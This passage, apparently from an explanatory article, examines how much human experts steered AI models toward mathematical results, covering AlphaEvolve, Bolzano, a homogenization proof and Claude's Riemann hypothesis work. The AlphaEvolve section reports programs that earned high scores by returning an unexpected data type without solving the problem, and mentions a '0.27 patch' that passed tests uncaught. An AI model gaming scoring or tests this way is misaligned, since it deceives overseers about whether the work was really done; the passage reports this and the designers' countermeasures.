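| Deriving the large-scale equation | People, because AIM rarely got it right |
| Showing that the equation has exactly one solution | AIM found suitable theorems, and people refined the details |
| Proving a basic property of the equation (ellipticity) | AIM wrote a nearly complete proof, and people also derived the result by hand |
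| Bounding the error of the approximation | AIM wrote a first version, which people broke into smaller steps and completed |
| Proving that certain solutions are smooth enough | AIM, after people suggested some theory |

The last two parts involved all four kinds of steering. AIM's first proof of the error bound looked convincing, but an expert who checked it closely found that it relied on a smoothness property AIM had not proved. The expert thought the property was true and asked for a proof, but AIM failed to produce one.

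The expert then suggested three mathematical tools, giving only their definitions and no proof outline. AIM succeeded with one of them, Schauder theory. The expert had not known whether any of the three would apply, so a user can supply a missing idea without knowing the solution. The expert had also learned from AIM's earlier failure that the property was harder to prove than it looked.

The first two rows of the table are out of date. People did the routine algebra by hand because AIM could not do it reliably, but by December 2025 Schwartz was leaving all the algebra to Claude and listed algebra among the model's strengths.

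Experts can also redirect a project with a brief instruction. *Bolzano* (Balko, Grebík and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system in which several models propose proofs and another checks them. One problem concerned how hard it is to find two inputs that give the same output. The system found a promising construction in four rounds, but its proof was flawed. An expert told it to keep the construction, drop the case-by-case analysis and show instead that there would almost certainly be some pairs of inputs with the same output that gave no help in finding a solution. Four rounds later, the system had a nearly complete proof.

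### Working out what to ask for

In these examples, the expert knew the project's goal. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who often had to work out part of the goal as they went along. Over three months, the mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites a computer program and keeps the versions that score best.

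Users of AlphaEvolve steer it mostly by changing the task. They write a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a function that scores each new version. In earlier observations, in-house experts usually began with a clear mathematical aim but left out constraints, which they noticed only when they saw the results. The researchers call this repeated revision of the goal "intentmaking". Users alternate between it and "sensemaking", in which they interpret what the system has found.

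One problem is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In-house experts found that AlphaEvolve did better on this problem when they asked it for a program that would search for good arrangements within a time limit, rather than for the best arrangement itself.

The scoring function can also be flawed. Some programs received high scores by returning an unexpected type of data. Like the 0.27 patch, they passed the test without solving the problem. Because a full run can last for days, the designers responded by adding a short trial run and a model that checks for known tricks of this kind.

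The mathematicians found new results and have published several papers. But the study describes how they worked without comparing them with people who never revised their goals, so it can't show how much the revisions helped. Everyone who wrote the study also works for Google DeepMind, which built AlphaEvolve.

### Light and heavy steering on the Riemann hypothesis

Two results from 2026 show that the amount of steering can vary widely, even on the same subject. The Riemann zeta function is a formula whose zeros (the inputs where it equals zero) contain detailed information about how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros that matter for this purpose lie on a single line.

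In August, Anthropic described how Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. He left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each work on part of a task. They ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going".

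Claude combined several existing lines of research to raise the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. This did not prove the hypothesis, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that a proof was no closer. But the Oxford mathematician James Maynard thought the result seemed to provide the "new real idea" that the problem had needed, according to TechSpot.

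Sumner chose the subject and kept the project going, while Claude supplied the mathematics and many of the checks. Two mathematicians at Anthropic and two outside specialists examined the proof only afterwards. Claude also helped write a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

Like "Are you sure?", "Keep going" adds no mathematical information, but it gives the model another attempt. Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude overcome its doubts about making progress. That is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report any attempts without encouragement, and the second attempt was also much deeper than the first.

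In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of his statement. Alpöge writes that he started himself and Claude on combining two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy" version of the problem, and then "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting". He says Claude then took over more and more of the work and "far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, he says Claude suggested how long a chain of constructions at the heart of the argument should be. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November.

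| | August result | November proof |
|---|---|---|
| Person steering | Not a mathematician | Research mathematician |
| Choice of direction | The person named the hypothesis, and Claude chose the approach | Alpöge chose the ideas to combine and where to apply them |
| Mathematical ideas | Claude's | Both contributed, with Claude ahead near the end |
| Confirmation | Lean and four mathematicians | Lean |

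People disagree about how much the proof depended on Alpöge. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that it needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and that current AI could not have found it alone. He quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics: "Levent made all the right (life) choices at the right time". Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* also concludes that this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise.

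Alpöge's own account supports giving Claude most of the credit. He says he is in awe of it and mentions tens of occasions like the one in his example. The August result also shows that a model can find a new approach to this subject without any mathematics from the person steering it. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who treats the proof as a milestone for AI and expects its methods to work for anything that people can reliably test.

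Alpöge's statement supports the middle position that his choice of direction was important and Claude then did much of the hardest work. It does not support Marcus's stronger claim, because a model that a person guided to a proof might also have found it another way. The August attempt, made without an expert, failed to prove the hypothesis, but it lasted only a few days and came before some of the advances on Alpöge's timeline, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

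Other mathematicians can't yet settle it by reading the proof. Experts told Quanta Magazine that the outline in Alpöge's statement made no sense to them, and one wrote, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." Lean establishes that the theorem is true, but it can't record whose idea each step was, so readers depend on Alpöge's account for that.

Lean also did the checking that fell to the experts in the two physics projects. Schwartz spent hours checking one formula that turned out to be wrong, and no test caught the 0.27 patch. As Marcus points out, few fields outside mathematics have anything comparable to Lean. In fields without such a tool, a model that generates ideas faster also gives the expert more to check.

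### Would the models have succeeded alone?

The best way to measure an expert's contribution would be to give the same model the same problem with and without the expert, several times each. None of these projects did that. Schwartz's single prompt failed, and so did AIM's first attempt at the homogenization problem, so those models needed some help. But in both cases the expert then gave many kinds of help at once, so we can't tell which were necessary.

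In *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 eight proof problems from their own field of statistics. They present four of these as successes. In three of the four, the models succeeded only after a short hint, such as a suggested strategy or a reference to a method in the literature. The researchers conclude that models are better at carrying out a strategy than at choosing one.

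That fits CLAX-PT and the homogenization proof, where the model did well once it had the right concept or tool. However, the researchers chose their problems in pairs to show one success and one failure each, so the four successes in eight don't measure how often models succeed. The August result is an exception because Claude found its own strategy after hundreds of failures. This suggests that a model can sometimes make up for a lack of direction by trying many approaches, if it can check them easily.

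Even the people involved can find it hard to say who contributed what. Balko and colleagues rated five of Bolzano's eight results as essentially autonomous, but one of the five, a proof in game theory, came after a human researcher had pointed out the direction. They also acknowledge that choosing a suitable problem is a real contribution. In the CLAX-PT project, the log recorded each fix but not who had proposed it, so Nguyen had to rely partly on memory.

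The authors' ties to AI companies matter more for these accounts than for the results, because a computer can check a Lean proof whoever wrote it but can't check a description of how little help the model had. Alpöge and Sumner work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and also published Schwartz's account. Schwartz's account is more persuasive than most about how much help the model had because it describes so many of Claude's faults.

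All these projects also succeeded, and people seldom write up the ones that don't. Schwartz says that he now does all his research with language models, usually on four or five projects at once, and that most of his attempts at ambitious problems fail.
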